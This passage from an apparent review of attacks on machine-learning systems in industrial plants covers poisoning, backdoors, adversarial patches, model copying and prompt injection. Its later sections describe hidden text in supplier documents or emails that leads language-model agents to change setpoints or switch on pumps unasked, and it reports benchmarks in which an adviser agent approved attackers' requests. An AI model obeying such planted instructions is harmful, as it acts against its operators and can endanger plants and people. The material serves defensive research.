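The server can defend against such a crude attack. If it limits each site's change to 1 degree, the malicious site moves the mean by at most 0.1 degrees a round, and the honest sites pull it back in the next. If it uses the median instead of the mean, the malicious change has no effect. But the median would also ignore an honest site whose pump really runs hotter than the others.

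A backdoor suits this setting better than a shift in the mean. Honest sites never see the trigger in their own data, so their updates do little to correct what the malicious site has taught the model. The server cannot easily detect the backdoor because, by design, it never receives the data behind an update. Good security at a plant owner's own site does not help if an intruder has taken over another participant.

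### What a parts list can show about a bought model

Many plants will buy a trained model or download one and adapt it. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, usually with the supplier, version and dependencies of each. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, the owner can look up which machines contain that component.

For the software that Walita and colleagues used, such a list would include TensorFlow 2.2.0, Keras 2.3.1 and NumPy 1.19.1. It would be identical for the clean detector and the backdoored one. The two detectors differ in the numbers that training produced, which also change every time a developer trains the model with new random settings.

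Some newer formats can also list the base model and the training datasets. The owner would then know which supplier to question, and which models to retrain if a dataset turned out to be bad. But the owner could not tell from a dataset's name that somebody had changed 5 per cent of its rows.

The owner can also look for the backdoor in the model itself. Walita and colleagues discuss three methods from image recognition, though they do not test them on their own attack:

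- Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least to its normal work, where a backdoor may be hiding. They expect this to damage an autoencoder badly, because its small inner layers are all needed to rebuild the readings.
- Activation clustering compares the network's internal activity on different inputs and looks for a group that stands apart. They consider this suitable for checking a model that an outside company has trained, but the published method needs examples that contain the trigger, which the buyer may not have.
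- Online inspection finds the part of an input that most influences the result and copies it into a known case, to see whether it changes the answer there too. This could expose the pump and valve states that form the trigger, at the price of a second detector with false alarms of its own.

According to a 2020 review cited by Walita and colleagues, no method works against every kind of backdoor. In 2023, they still considered backdoor detection an open research problem. A scan that finds no backdoor therefore gives some reassurance about a supplied model, but plant operators should not rely on it alone.

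### Do access control, signing and change management already close these routes?

Supporters of the established-controls view can answer that an attacker needs access to the training data or the supplier, and that plants already know how to control both. This is a good answer to part of Walita and colleagues' attack. Separate approval for changes to training data would make an insider's work harder. To present the trigger, the intruder must also alter data passing from the supervisory system to the detector, a link inside the plant network. If the plant protects that link well, the backdoor may go unused for years.

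Established protections are weaker against poisoning through a sensor. In the studies by Kravchik and his co-authors, the attacker never enters the protected network, but can replace a remote sensor, reprogram it, influence it from outside or send false data along its cable. A locked cabinet helps, and authenticated signals would stop tampering on the cable, but neither helps once the sensor itself is compromised, because it is authorised to report and its signature would be valid. According to Kravchik and his co-authors, spare sensors add little protection because they usually have the same location, safeguards and supplier as the sensor they back up.

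Signing has a similar limit for supplied models. It proves only who delivered the file and that nobody has altered it since. If the company that trained the detector is the attacker, or an intruder got into its systems before it signed the file, a model with a backdoor can still carry a valid signature.

Change management could help more, but many plants would have to apply it differently. A detector that retrains every week may change thousands of parameters without the change ticket an engineer needs to edit one line of a PLC program. The plant could treat each retraining as a change to control equipment. It would keep the previous model, record which readings went into the new one, and test both on a fixed set of normal data and recorded attacks before the new one goes live. If the new model missed attacks that the old one caught, an engineer would have to find out why.

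Such a test would probably have exposed several of the poisoned SWaT detectors, since they missed attacks beyond the one the poisoning was meant to hide. It would be much less likely to find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test set. The procedure is ordinary engineering practice, but testers have to know what the model should detect and keep good examples of attacks. That is close to what proponents of the model-protection view recommend.

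These experiments show that a plant can restrict access to its training server, verify every signature and still train its detector on an intruder's data. None of them took place on a working plant, so they cannot show how often anyone would attempt such an attack. Plants that retrain automatically from remote sensors are most at risk. Retraining once a year, after an engineer has checked the readings against manual measurements, gives an intruder far fewer chances to influence the model but leaves the detector out of date for longer.

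## What an attacker must reach and know

In most of these experiments, the attacker could already falsify sensor readings. An attacker who can falsify the example tank's readings can make the PLC overfill it, whether or not the plant has a learned detector. Deceiving the detector takes extra work and helps the attacker only if it keeps someone from stopping the attack in time.

### When deceiving a model is worth the trouble

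Suppose an attack costs the plant h dollars an hour until somebody stops it. If the detector raises its alarm, that happens after T₁ hours. If the attacker deceives the detector, it happens after T₂ hours. The deception then adds

extra damage = h × (T₂ − T₁)

An intruder might falsify the pump current so that the soft sensor shows the right thickness while the product is too thick, which costs 500 dollars an hour. If the detector catches this within an hour, the loss is 500 dollars. If the intruder also evades the detector, the twice-daily laboratory test catches the error after 12 hours at most, and the loss is up to 6,000 dollars. Evading the detector therefore adds at most 5,500 dollars to the loss. With three laboratory tests a day instead of two, it would add at most 3,500 dollars.

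Deception adds nothing when the two times are equal. The edited PLC program raised the tank level by 70 centimetres in just under 12 minutes, so if operators take 20 minutes to respond to an alarm, the batch is spoiled with or without deception. The times are also equal at a plant where nobody acts on the detector's alarms. Such plants are probably common, since Dragos found that few organisations have clear criteria for starting a cyber investigation. An extortionist who wants the owner to notice the attack also gains nothing from concealing it.

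Concealment also slows the attacker down, which is why the intruder with the device on the sensor wire needed almost two hours instead of 12 minutes.

Misdirected maintenance can delay discovery further. If a manipulated maintenance model wrongly identifies the flow meter as the cause of the mismatch in the tank's records, a technician may spend a day replacing the meter while the attack continues, and staff may then stop investigating.

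The objection is much weaker where the model's output controls the process. If an AI system determines the setpoint, or a camera controls which containers leave the plant, deceiving the model may be the attacker's only way to cause the harm.

### Five kinds of access

| What the attacker can reach | In the example plant | What it allows | What usually stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical scene | The containers on the line, or the lens of the inspection camera | Misleading the camera without any network access | Locked doors, and staff who notice |
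| A query interface | A supplier's cloud service that scores the plant's readings | Copying the model, or trying out false readings on it | Logins and limits on the number of queries |
| Sensor data | The wire from the level sensor, or the link to the detector | Evasion, and poisoning if the plant retrains on those readings | Locked cabinets, separated networks, authenticated signals |
| Training data | The stored months of normal readings | Poisoning and backdoors | Access control and approval of changes |
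| The model file | The server that runs the detector | Full knowledge of the model, or replacing it | Access control, hashes and signatures |

These kinds of access overlap. If a model is retrained on sensor data, an attacker who can reach the sensor can also alter the training data. *CamPI*, a study of attacks on cameras, describes an attack that falls between access to the scene and access to the sensor data. The attacker injects signals into a camera's power supply, which produces stripes in the picture. This requires access to a power line, but not to the object or the network.

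For sensor data, training data and the model file, the obstacles in the last column are mostly ordinary industrial security measures, which supports the established-controls view. These measures help much less with a camera, or with a model that a supplier runs for many customers.

### Stickers in front of a camera

Anyone who can put something in front of a camera can change its data. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes earlier attacks in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign, or made a piece of paper that caused a network to label the objects beside it as a toaster. The paper's own method puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the objects unchanged. People hardly notice the dots in the resulting images unless they know what to look for.

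Kim and colleagues describe two studies that apply the idea to factories. Okada and Mitsunaga proposed using transparent stickers to attack image recognition in industrial automation and tested the attack on MVTec AD, a public set of images for detecting defects in industrial products. Okada and a larger team also developed a way to attach patches that suits cameras at a fixed angle.

The inspection camera in the example plant probably makes the attacker's work easier because it photographs every container from the same position under the same lamp. A pattern that works on one container therefore has a good chance of working on the next, whereas a doctored stop sign has to mislead a camera that approaches it from a distance in changing light.

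A sticker that makes the camera accept every container would soon arouse suspicion. If 2 per cent of containers are bad and the line fills 500 a day, the camera normally rejects about ten. The chance of a day with no bad containers is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000, so a supervisor who reads the daily reject count would know something was wrong. A sticker that hides only one rare defect is more dangerous, because the count would barely change.

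An owner can check for both without machine learning expertise. Staff can clean the lens at the start of each shift and send through a few containers with known defects. Tests on a public dataset cannot show how many plants do this, or how long a sticker would last in a plant that does.

### A robot that grips the wrong thing

*Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) follows an attack through to its physical effect. In the study, a UR10e, a robotic arm made to work close to people, takes a card from a person's hand. A camera above the gripper films the card, and the neural network YOLO v3 locates it. The gripper closes once the reported position has stayed the same for two seconds. An industrial company had developed the card detector as a case study, so the target was not a production line.

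The team stuck a printed patch on the card. They calculated the patch from 50 photographs, changing it step by step so that the network became less confident about the card and more confident that the hand was a card. As they did so, they varied the patch's position, changed its size by up to 20 per cent, and corrected for differences between the digital and printed versions. They estimate that a ten-second video would give an attacker enough pictures.

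A patch meant only to confuse the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In another 20 trials, a patch meant to make the gripper close on the person's hand did so five times. In the other 15, the gripper closed somewhere else but never on the card. The paper also reports a combined success rate of 57.5 per cent, but this figure mixes two different outcomes. The relevant figure for the risk of injury is five out of 20, which is high for a machine that works beside people.

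The results on digital images call for more caution. The team reports 100 per cent success for the patch that only confuses the detector, but it counted any shift in the card's reported position as a success, and the smallest shift was half a pixel in a picture 2,000 pixels wide.

Although an attacker needs only a card to carry out this attack, preparing it requires much more. Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the network's structure and parameters from one computer and the rules for sending commands from another. The patch is easy to see, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that recognises hands might defeat the attack.

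The arm has 14 built-in safety functions, including a limit on force. The team considers them insufficient against deliberate attacks but writes that they protect people from severe harm and made it possible to run the trials with human hands. This is fairly good evidence for the engineering-limits view, because the force limit held regardless of what the network detected.

Some attacks on robots may need no knowledge of the network. Kim and colleagues describe how Li and others exploited a mobile robot's obstacle avoidance to lure it to a chosen place.

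### Copying a model with questions

The experiment by Pasikhani and colleagues showed that knowing the model makes a large difference. An attacker without access to the model file can try to build a copy of the model.

Attackers usually learn about a model by querying it. Slides on a Japanese government website by the security firm Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions (2025) describe the method for image recognition. The attacker sends the target many ordinary pictures, records the label it returns for each, and trains their own model on the pairs. According to the firm, researchers have reported that this worked against commercial services.

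For the two-tank detector the attacker needs very few questions. It raises an alarm when the two levels differ by more than some fixed gap, which the attacker knows to be between 0 and 1 on the scaled readings. The attacker asks about a gap of 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after n questions the uncertainty is

1 / 2ⁿ

An attacker can locate the threshold to within a thousandth, or three millimetres of liquid, with ten queries. A detector with 80 sensors has a far more complicated boundary that would take many more queries to locate, which is why limiting the number of queries helps.

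Researchers measure how good a copy is by its fidelity:

fidelity = test inputs on which copy and original agree / all test inputs

A copy of a detector can agree with the original on most test inputs and still be of little use to an attacker. Suppose the original classifies 9,400 of 10,000 test inputs as normal and raises an alarm for the other 600. A copy that answers "normal" to everything agrees with the original on 9,400 inputs and scores 0.94, but an attacker could not use it to learn which false readings will pass. The attacker needs a copy that agrees with the original near the boundary between normal and alarm, and an average over ordinary data hardly measures that agreement.

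The attacker also needs a way to query the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns models that detect network intrusions, points out that these systems are not designed for outsiders to query and that real attackers cannot see a deployed model's gradients. The same is true of a detector that runs on a server inside a plant and returns results only to its operators. A model that a supplier offers as a cloud service does have a query interface, which an attacker might get access to by becoming a customer.

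### Side channels and explanations

A model can also leak information through the hardware it runs on. A chip's power use and running time depend on the calculations it performs, so an attacker who measures them can work out parts of the model. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Chandrasekar and others, who used this method because copying a model through queries is expensive. They worked with small devices such as field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. In another study, Zhang and others extracted a model by hiding malicious circuits in FPGAs that a cloud provider rents out.

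At the example plant, the first method would suit someone who can reach a device in a cabinet beside the tank, but that person could also cut the sensor wire. Side channels matter more when many plants use the same product, because an attacker can buy one, take it apart at leisure and use what they learn to attack those plants.

Tools that explain a model's decisions may also help attackers. Sánchez Collado tested this in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (2026), using a laboratory grid at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The tests covered intrusion detection, the recognition of power disturbances and industrial cameras. He found that explanations reduced attackers' uncertainty, helped them choose how to change the input and made models easier to copy. If the tank's detector displays "alarm, mainly because level and inflow do not match", an intruder who can see the screen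 knows which readings to change next. Operators need the same message to find faults, so it makes more sense to restrict who can see explanations than to remove them.

### Substitutes, and grids without learned models

An attacker who cannot query the target can build a substitute from other data and hope that an attack that works on the substitute will also work on the target. The evidence is mixed. In the study by Erba and colleagues, a substitute worked as well on BATADAL as full knowledge of the detector, but poisoned data that Kravchik's team prepared for one type of neural network failed against another. A substitute probably works best when it resembles the target, and an attacker may not know whether it does.

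Kim and colleagues list several substitutes for industrial models. Guo and others built a substitute for a soft sensor and used knowledge of the process to choose the false values. Afrin and Ardakanian attacked models that estimate the state of a power distribution network (the voltages and flows that nobody measures directly). They assumed the attacker knew neither the network's physical model nor the design of the learned model.

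Real power grids rely mainly on physics-based algorithms, so Bhattacharjee and others designed their attack using a neural network that imitates such an algorithm. Kim and colleagues describe the attack as white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model completely, whereas Bhattacharjee and others call it black-box in their paper's title. Both can be right if the attacker knows the imitation completely but not the grid's own algorithm.

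Where a grid's essential calculations rely on physics and contain nothing learned, an attacker cannot poison or backdoor them by tampering with training data. The attacker can still use machine learning to get around them. A neural network that imitates the tank equation, for example, would provide a convenient way to search for false readings that satisfy it, even though the plant's own check is a single line of arithmetic. As with a learned detector, whether a given set of false readings can pass depends on how many sensors the attacker controls.

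### What a model reveals about its training data

Models tend to fit their training data slightly better than other data, and an attacker can use this difference to guess whether a particular record was in the training set. Researchers call this membership inference and report the share of correct guesses. If half the test records come from the training set, random guessing scores about 0.5.

Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others on models that monitor industrial processes. The attacker in the experiment could use the model only through its interface but still inferred information about its training data. Luqman and others found a similar weakness in federated learning, even with measures to anonymize the data.

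The privacy risk is obvious for a hospital, but the example plant's risk is mostly commercial, since a competitor might learn that the plant had run a certain recipe. A poisoner who has fed false readings into the plant for a month could use the method more directly, to check whether the readings ended up in the training data before relying on them.

### What is on record

The experiments by Erba, Kravchik, Walita, Pasikhani, Jia and their colleagues used test rigs, simulations or recorded data. None of them is a confirmed attack by a criminal or a hostile state on a model in a working plant. Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that the risks of AI "are no longer theoretical", but the real incident they describe there is an espionage campaign in which intruders used a language model against about 30 organisations. That incident does not show whether anyone has deceived an industrial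 model. These studies did not set out to search incident databases and government advisories systematically, so they cannot establish that no such case exists.

MITRE ATLAS publishes case studies as well as attack techniques, and some of the case studies don't describe crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed examples mainly from that collection and sorted them by what limited the danger. In one category, academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against real production systems. In another, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. Such cases show that a weakness exists but are poor evidence of how often criminals exploit it.

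Evidence from outside industrial settings supports the same conclusion. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, citing what it calls abundant real-world evidence. The team included researchers at Meta and the security company Norton, which both face large numbers of attackers every day. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the team did not identify any attacker who computes gradients.

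In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cites Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence. This shows that the claim remains current among researchers, but citing it does not check whether it still holds.

The finding is also narrower than its title may suggest, because it concerns the attackers' method, not their target. An intruder who shifts a sensor reading by trial and error until the alarm stops has deceived a model without computing any gradient. According to the 2026 paper, the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple changes that an attacker makes without knowing or querying the model. A defender who prepares only for the sophisticated attacks in the research literature may therefore be testing for the wrong attacks.

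### Rare attacks or poor detection

An empty record is informative only if somebody would have noticed an attack. Suppose there have been 20 attacks on industrial models, and that each had a probability p of being recognised and published. The probability that none appears on the record is

(1 − p)²⁰

If p is 0.5, the probability of an empty record after 20 attacks is about one in a million, so the empty record would be strong evidence against 20 attacks. If p is 0.05, the probability is 0.36, and the empty record would be very weak evidence.

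There are good reasons to think p has been low. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to such attacks. One analyst said phishing and malware were the top threat and attacks on models looked "futuristic".

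The interviews are old and provide little evidence about plants. The sample included ten cybersecurity organisations and one food processor but had no category for power or water companies. When asked which attack would hurt most, ten respondents chose poisoning and six chose model theft. Nobody chose deceptive objects in the physical world. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. An operator of robotic arms might have answered differently.

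Later figures for industry do not suggest that detection has become good. Dragos estimates that few OT networks have meaningful monitoring, and some respondents to the 2026 SANS survey did not know whether their AI systems could send commands to equipment. Plant operators who do not know this are unlikely to recognise a poisoned detector.

The probability of discovering an attack also depends on the kind of attack. If a tank overflows or a robot injures someone, investigators will look for a cause, but they may blame a faulty sensor if every program matches its approved version. If an attacker makes a product slightly worse for a month, there may be no investigation. The owner of a stolen model may never learn of the theft. The lack of recorded attacks on models is therefore moderate evidence that conspicuous ones haven't happened, but almost no evidence about those that are hard to notice.

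There is separate evidence, however, that elaborate attacks on industrial models are probably rare today. Intruders still get into plants with stolen logins and can then send commands that the equipment has to obey, so most of them have no need to study a detector. Apruzzese's team also found simple tactics in businesses that watch closely for abuse, where elaborate attacks are less likely to go unnoticed.

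Sánchez Collado, by contrast, argues that attackers who threaten the energy sector are persistent, well funded and often backed by states, so they would exploit any information a model exposes. That is a plausible reason to prepare. His review of 34 studies also found that most research concerns attacks on integrity, which try to make a model decide wrongly, and he suggests that this focus reflects the most immediate threat. The inference is weak, because researchers also choose topics for which they have data and can measure success.

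Better records would help to settle the question. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended that developers log important events in their machine learning systems and send the logs to the tools security staff already use. At the example plant, this would mean keeping the detector's inputs, its scores and every version of the model. But with the device on the sensor wire, those logs would contain only normal scores, so an investigator would also need a measurement of the tank from another source.

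## Language models and agents connected to plant systems

Most of the attacks described so far use numbers or pictures, which the attacker often has to calculate. A language model takes text as input, so an attacker can write the attack in ordinary sentences, and a plant receives text from many outsiders. In tests, such text has made assistants operate mock equipment without their users asking them to.

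### What assistants and agents do

Language models can search a plant's manuals and summarise its alarms. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) lists other uses that researchers have tried, such as comparing suppliers' offers, planning maintenance and extracting information from chemical safety data sheets.

Other assistants draft material for engineers to use. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) describes one from the research organisation Fraunhofer and Mitsubishi Electric that drafts PLC code using retrieved documents and compiles it in the chat window. *AI Security, Exploring DevOps use cases with an eye for security* (2026), a slide deck from the industrial software company AVEVA, goes further and proposes connecting language models to control systems to find the causes of faults and to generate or update operator screens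 and the settings of individual signals.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a surrounding program to act. The program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values it requires. When the model writes a tool's name and values in the agreed format, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A model working in such a loop is called an agent.

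The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives tools a common format. Under OPC UA, a widely used industrial communication standard, a machine can already offer its functions for other software to call. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains how a connector can present each of these functions to the model as a tool. In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built connectors for the protocols OPC UA, MQTT and Modbus. Their Modbus connector has 17 tools, some of which write to registers, the numbered memory locations where a PLC keeps values such as a setpoint.

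### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

A PLC keeps its program separate from its inputs, so it treats any number from a level sensor as a level and never as code. A language model, by contrast, receives the owner's rules, the engineer's question, a page of a manual and the results of earlier tool calls as one stream of text. It has learned from examples which parts to obey, but this can fail on text written to mislead it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes prompt injection to the model's inability to reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content.

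*Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, by the security blogger veganmosfet (2025), shows the exact text that a small Qwen model received. Tool results came after the same marker that opens the user's turn, and a second label identified them as tool output. Only the model's training makes it treat tool results and user input differently.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model, while in an indirect one the attacker leaves it in a document or web page that the model will read later. According to *AgentSys* (2026), the indirect form can do more harm because an honest user triggers it just by asking for the document, the agent's tools extend the damage beyond a bad answer, and an attacker can plant the same instruction in many places without contacting any victim.

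### Who writes what the assistant reads

Plants usually have far looser rules about who may write text than about who may change a setpoint. The table lists typical texts.

| Text | Who can write it | When an assistant might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance tickets and shift notes | Any employee or contractor | When it drafts a work order |
| Manuals, data sheets and advisories | The supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems | When someone asks about a limit or a spare part |
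| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | When it summarises the inbox |
| Tag descriptions, the free-text labels attached to signals | Plant engineers and outside integrators | When it explains an alarm |
| Log entries | Anyone whose failed login leaves a user name in the log | When it investigates a fault or a break-in |

An attacker can write some log entries without breaking into the system. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested malicious log entries on language models that help security staff in ordinary computer networks. On average, 26.6 per cent of the injections succeeded against a plain prompt and 11.8 per cent against the strongest defence. One technique, which supplied a misleading context, distorted 96 per cent of GPT-4o mini's summaries under the plain prompt, while another never worked. A successful injection could make the model recommend no action on a confirmed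 attack. The study did not test assistants that summarise plant alarms, but they do much the same job.

### A supplier's document at the example plant

The manufacturer of the example plant's pump sends a revised data sheet. An intruder in the manufacturer's email system has added text, invisible to human readers, that tells any assistant to raise the tank's setpoint to 2.7 metres. The plant's owner has given its assistant a write-back path so that it can adjust the setpoint for different products. When an engineer asks the assistant what has changed in the data sheet, the model writes a correct summary and also a call to the tool that changes the setpoint. The surrounding program runs the call.

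| Boundary | What reaches it | Why it lets this through |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall between the internet and the office | A PDF from a known supplier | The sender is approved and the file contains no malware |
| Access rule on the document store | The assistant's account opening a file | Reading supplier documents is what the account is for |
| Firewall between office and plant | A connection from the assistant's server to the connector | The owner opened this route for the assistant |
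| Access rule on the connector | A valid login and a request to change the setpoint | The assistant's account has that right |
| Protocol monitor | A well-formed write to the setpoint register | The sender, the register and the type of command are the same as on any other day |

The agent acts with its own valid credentials, and nobody has stolen a password or forged a message. Every rule correctly determines whether the account may perform the action, but none checks who prompted the agent to perform it.

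According to *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026), few plants have adopted the secured version of Modbus, which appeared only in 2018. Better authentication would not change the outcome, though, because the command really does come from the assistant and would pass a PLC's check of the sender.

This attack hides much less than false sensor readings do, because the level sensor works properly and the operator's screen shows both the new setpoint and the rising level. With the valve shut, a simple high-level alarm at 2.4 metres would sound in under seven minutes. An attacker who requested a setpoint of 2.3 metres would stay below that alarm and might still spoil the batch.

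Afterwards, an investigator would find the write command in the connector's log. If the assistant had used the engineer's login, the log would attribute the setpoint change to the engineer. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want the logs to distinguish the AI system's identity from that of any ordinary user or machine. Even then, the log would identify only the assistant. To find the cause, the investigator would also need a copy of the model's input at the time.

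### Tests with real assistants and connectors

The closest published test of this case is *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025), which linked Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4, to a mock-up of Siemens' WinCC supervisory system through an open-source connector. An email attachment contained hidden text. Asked only for a summary, the assistant wrote one and then switched on a pump. In the scenario, the engineer had grown tired of confirmation requests and had chosen to always accept them, so no request appeared. The post attributes the attack to the way agents handle untrusted text and identifies no bug in the connector. It documents one successful attack and gives no failure rate.

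In the follow-up, veganmosfet tested six models with a home-made agent and a mock supervisory system. All six switched on the pump after fetching a web page with hidden text, even though the tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. The same text worked on the four open models, which ranged from 4 to 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 needed texts written specially for them, and GPT-5 took the most effort.

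The agent in that test had no permission checks, so the result measures only the models' own resistance. The tester could also revise the text until it worked, while an attacker who sends one document to an unfamiliar plant has to guess which model will read it and which tools the model has. Later models may resist better.

Xavier and colleagues tested their connectors in 870 runs against mock equipment, without a language model or an attacker. In one task, a test program tried 30 times to write through a Modbus connector set to read-only, and the connector blocked every attempt. When writing is allowed, the connector rejects any value outside 0 to 65,535, the range a register can hold. This check does not stop dangerous values within that range. If the example tank's setpoint register counts in millimetres, the connector would accept a level of 65 metres for a tank three metres high.

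### Tests with made-up documents and simulated control rooms

Other experiments are larger but further from real equipment. Watson and colleagues tested whether a document can change what a model writes, which is the first half of the supplier case. They gave five models six kinds of synthetic industrial paperwork, including safety data sheets, maintenance records and suppliers' offers. Of 3,000 injections, 65.1 per cent succeeded. The rate was 57.0 per cent when the instruction was in the document and 73.2 per cent when it came at the end of the prompt.

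The choice of model made the largest difference. A Claude Sonnet model followed 10.7 per cent of the injections, GPT-4o 55.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 89.7 per cent. Three of the five models were small open ones that each followed more than 80 per cent, which raised the average. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one worked best, succeeding in 45 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet and in all of them on GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. These replacements are the main worry for a plant, because a false pressure limit in a data sheet is harder to notice than a broken file format.

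The figures are reported more precisely than the method justifies. The team counted successes by searching the output for text that it took as a sign of success. In one case, Claude Sonnet explained that it had ignored the false price, and such a search could count that mention as a success. The described design should also have produced 4,500 trials instead of 3,000, and the paper names two different versions of the Claude model.

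*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether messages can push a team of agents into an unsafe action. Five agents with different roles run a simulated nuclear power plant, and an attacker sends them up to ten messages. One of the four message channels carries vendor advisories and draft procedures, which are similar to the supplier's data sheet. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, and the simulator uses fixed rules to determine whether this has happened.

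The team replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent succeeded against each model. No attack defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one. Tests with recorded attacks probably understate the danger. In a larger test, an attacking program wrote new messages for each model and succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 23.7 per cent of sessions and against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 per cent.

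In one experiment, adding a second model to check the first had opposite results for two teams of agents. With all the optional safeguards switched on, adding an agent as safety adviser cut the rate of successful attacks on the GPT team from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent, but the rate on the Claude team rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. In the Claude team's logs, the adviser approved many requests from attackers who posed as someone in authority. Each figure comes from 72 sessions, and Lee and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone relies on the largest differences. The plant is also an abstract text simulation, so the rates are weak evidence about a real reactor.

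Injected instructions can also spread between agents. In the simulated robot team in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an injection aimed at one robot sometimes led its teammates to carry out the harmful action. Giving each robot its own call to the language model reduced this, but an attacker could get around the separation through the robots' shared memory.

### Controller code that passes its checks

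An assistant that only drafts PLC code needs no write-back path, because an engineer loads the program. Protection then depends on the engineer noticing faults in the code. Two benchmarks suggest that such faults are hard to notice even when nobody has tampered with the model.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write PLC programs for 301 tasks. They compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan, which is one pass through the PLC's cycle. Of 9,632 results, 83.99 per cent compiled but only 72.07 per cent behaved correctly. Some errors lasted only a few scans. In a sample of 157 faulty programs, a tester who compared only the final outputs would have missed 98.

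*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran code written by language models on simulated machinery. GPT-5.5 completed 83.96 per cent of the easy cases but 24.51 per cent of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Of the cases whose programs passed a basic check of format and signals, 37.33 per cent still failed or broke a safety rule. For example, a program may close a gripper, wait a fixed time and then lift, whether or not the gripper is holding anything.

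The same mistake on the example tank would be a program that pumps for 2,000 seconds instead of until the sensor reads 2 metres. An engineer who tested it only on an empty tank with the valve shut would approve it, because the water would stop at 2 metres. If the tank already held one metre of water, the program would keep pumping towards three metres, and the safety system would have to cut the power at 2.8.

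If accidental errors pass such checks, deliberately inserted ones could too. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) reports secondhand that prompt injection sometimes introduced unsafe commands into PLC code written by GPT models. Neither benchmark included an attacker, so the claim that sabotaged code could reach a plant this way is supported mainly by argument.

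### How far read-only access helps

None of these tests traced a document's effects as far as physical equipment. Supporters of the established-controls view can add that the dangerous step has a familiar remedy, least privilege. The owner treats the agent like any other remote user, gives it only the rights its task requires, and lets it read plant data but not write any. This works against the supplier's document because no wording can make the assistant change a setpoint if the connector has no tool for it and the supervisory system rejects writes from its account. veganmosfet recommends both measures and distinguishes them from instructions in the prompt, which a model may fail to follow. The 30 refused writes in the test by Xavier and colleagues are modest evidence that a connector can enforce such a limit.

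The limit has to sit outside the model, and the owner has to know that it is there. In the SANS survey reported by Help Net Security, about half of the operational AI deployments had or might have had a write-back path, so owners could count on read-only access in at most the other half. These figures do not measure exposure to prompt injection, because they cover every kind of AI, and many of the systems may be numerical optimisers that never read a supplier's document. Some owners presumably chose write-back deliberately because they bought the system for automatic adjustment, which they would have to give up under read-only access.

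Even with read-only access, the assistant's answers can be manipulated. Suppose the altered data sheet contains no command and only states that the new pump needs a level of at least 2.7 metres. The assistant repeats this in its summary, and the engineer enters the new setpoint herself. Her login is valid, and the firewalls and the protocol monitor again do not block the change. Watson and colleagues recommend checking such values against several sources. At the example plant, the engineer could look up the level in the approved operating manual, but she would have to open it herself rather than ask the assistant what it says.

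## Whether AI removes the need for rare skill and time

Few intruders know how to work out what a plant's equipment does and how to misuse it, and even skilled ones used to need days or weeks. In tests in 2026, AI systems did much of this work with little human help. In the best-documented real case, however, the intruder's AI found a route towards a water utility's control systems but failed to get past a login page.

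### What CSET expected in 2020

In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) forecast how machine learning would change attacks on industrial systems. It expected attackers to produce false sensor readings that make a plant damage itself, hide conventional attacks from machine-learning detectors, and model a plant's process in advance so that fewer attacks would fail. CSET thought this modeling would help skilled attackers but not less sophisticated ones.

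The reasoning suited the machine learning of the time. To model the example tank, an attacker would have to copy months of readings from the historian, train a model on them and understand the model well enough to plan an attack with it. Someone who can do that is already a capable attacker. CSET therefore advised plants to guard the historian.

Language models weaken this argument because they have learned from large amounts of public text before an attacker uses them. In a TechTarget article, the specialist Thielemann worries that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so anyone determined enough could learn about a plant's control loops.

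Most of the tests below measured what AI could do almost alone, and one paired it with an expert. None gave the same AI to novices and experts and compared how much each group improved, which would have tested CSET's forecast directly.

### Reaching the control network

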